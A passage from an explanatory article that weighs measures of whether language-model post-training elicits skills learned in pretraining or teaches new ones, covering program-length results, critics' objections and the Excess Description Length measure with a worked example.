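After post-training, programs of about 10,000 bits were enough to reach the same performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that post-training surfaces what a model learned in pretraining in the exact sense that it makes that performance far easier to reach. They acknowledge that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the drop in program length. Mid-training between the two checkpoints may also explain some of it.

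The definition also treats post-trained weights as free, so whatever post-training put into them doesn't count towards the program's length. The program would therefore shrink whether post-training had drawn out an old skill or taught a new one. In a summary for general readers, Vergara-Browne and colleagues say their findings support the intuition that post-training doesn't add much new information. The short programs for pretrained models support this, but the drop in length after post-training isn't evidence for it.

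### Replies to critics

Raghavendra's team and Lambert had objected that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that their definition includes the level of performance, and that reaching some levels may require any amount of information. With a 151-kilobyte program, about the size of one photograph in a standard image collection, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K. Their largest programs barely improved on that score.

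This reply reconciles the early gains with the later ones but also weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide how short a program or how high a score counts as superficial, so they report the whole curve instead of setting a threshold. People who accept every number can therefore still disagree about whether the hypothesis is true, citing either the 545 bytes that produced 72.2% or the 25 million bits that Olmo3-7B needed for IFEval.

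Chen and colleagues called a skill superficial if retraining only the output layer could produce it, and found that maths needed more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this method on Olmo3-7B and got programs that were neither short nor accurate. They also see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single layer can read out. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but the output-layer experiment tests whether the base model's existing processing is enough. Program length doesn't measure this, because even a very short program can change the processing in every layer.

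Program length also doesn't measure how much a model learns while the program runs. Marks and colleagues note that networks that started from random weights have become superhuman at Go and chess without any human games. A program for this could be short, since it needs little more than the rules and a training method, but the training creates the whole skill. A short program therefore shows that little outside information was needed, but not that the skill was already there.

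The published lengths may also be far from the shortest possible. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closes 95% of it. Ten thousand 16-bit weights take up 20 kilobytes.

### Counting what each example teaches

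Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure aimed more directly at the difference between eliciting and teaching. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of bits the model needs to encode the $i$th training response just before it trains on it, and $L$ the average number the finished model needs for an unseen response. The information absorbed from $n$ examples is

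$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

If encoding four responses in turn takes 12, 5, 3 and 2 bits, and the finished model needs 2 bits for a new one, the model has absorbed 14 bits, which is the total of 22 minus the 8 that four responses would take at the final rate. Memorizing random answers wouldn't count, because it wouldn't reduce the number of bits needed for unseen responses.

Donoway and colleagues expect drawing out an existing ability and teaching a new one to produce different learning curves. When a model already has an ability, one example may be enough to show which ability the user wants. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one sample answer shows which is wanted. When a task has many unfamiliar parts, each example helps more as the model gets closer to having seen them all. Seeing all of 20 equally common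 parts takes about 72 random examples on average.

Donoway and colleagues derived their curves from simplified mathematical cases, so the curves are predictions about language models, not findings. Format complicates the curves because a model learns it quickly, which produces an early burst of progress even when the underlying skill is new. They therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. Raghavendra's team counted errors and found a similar sequence, with format stabilizing first.
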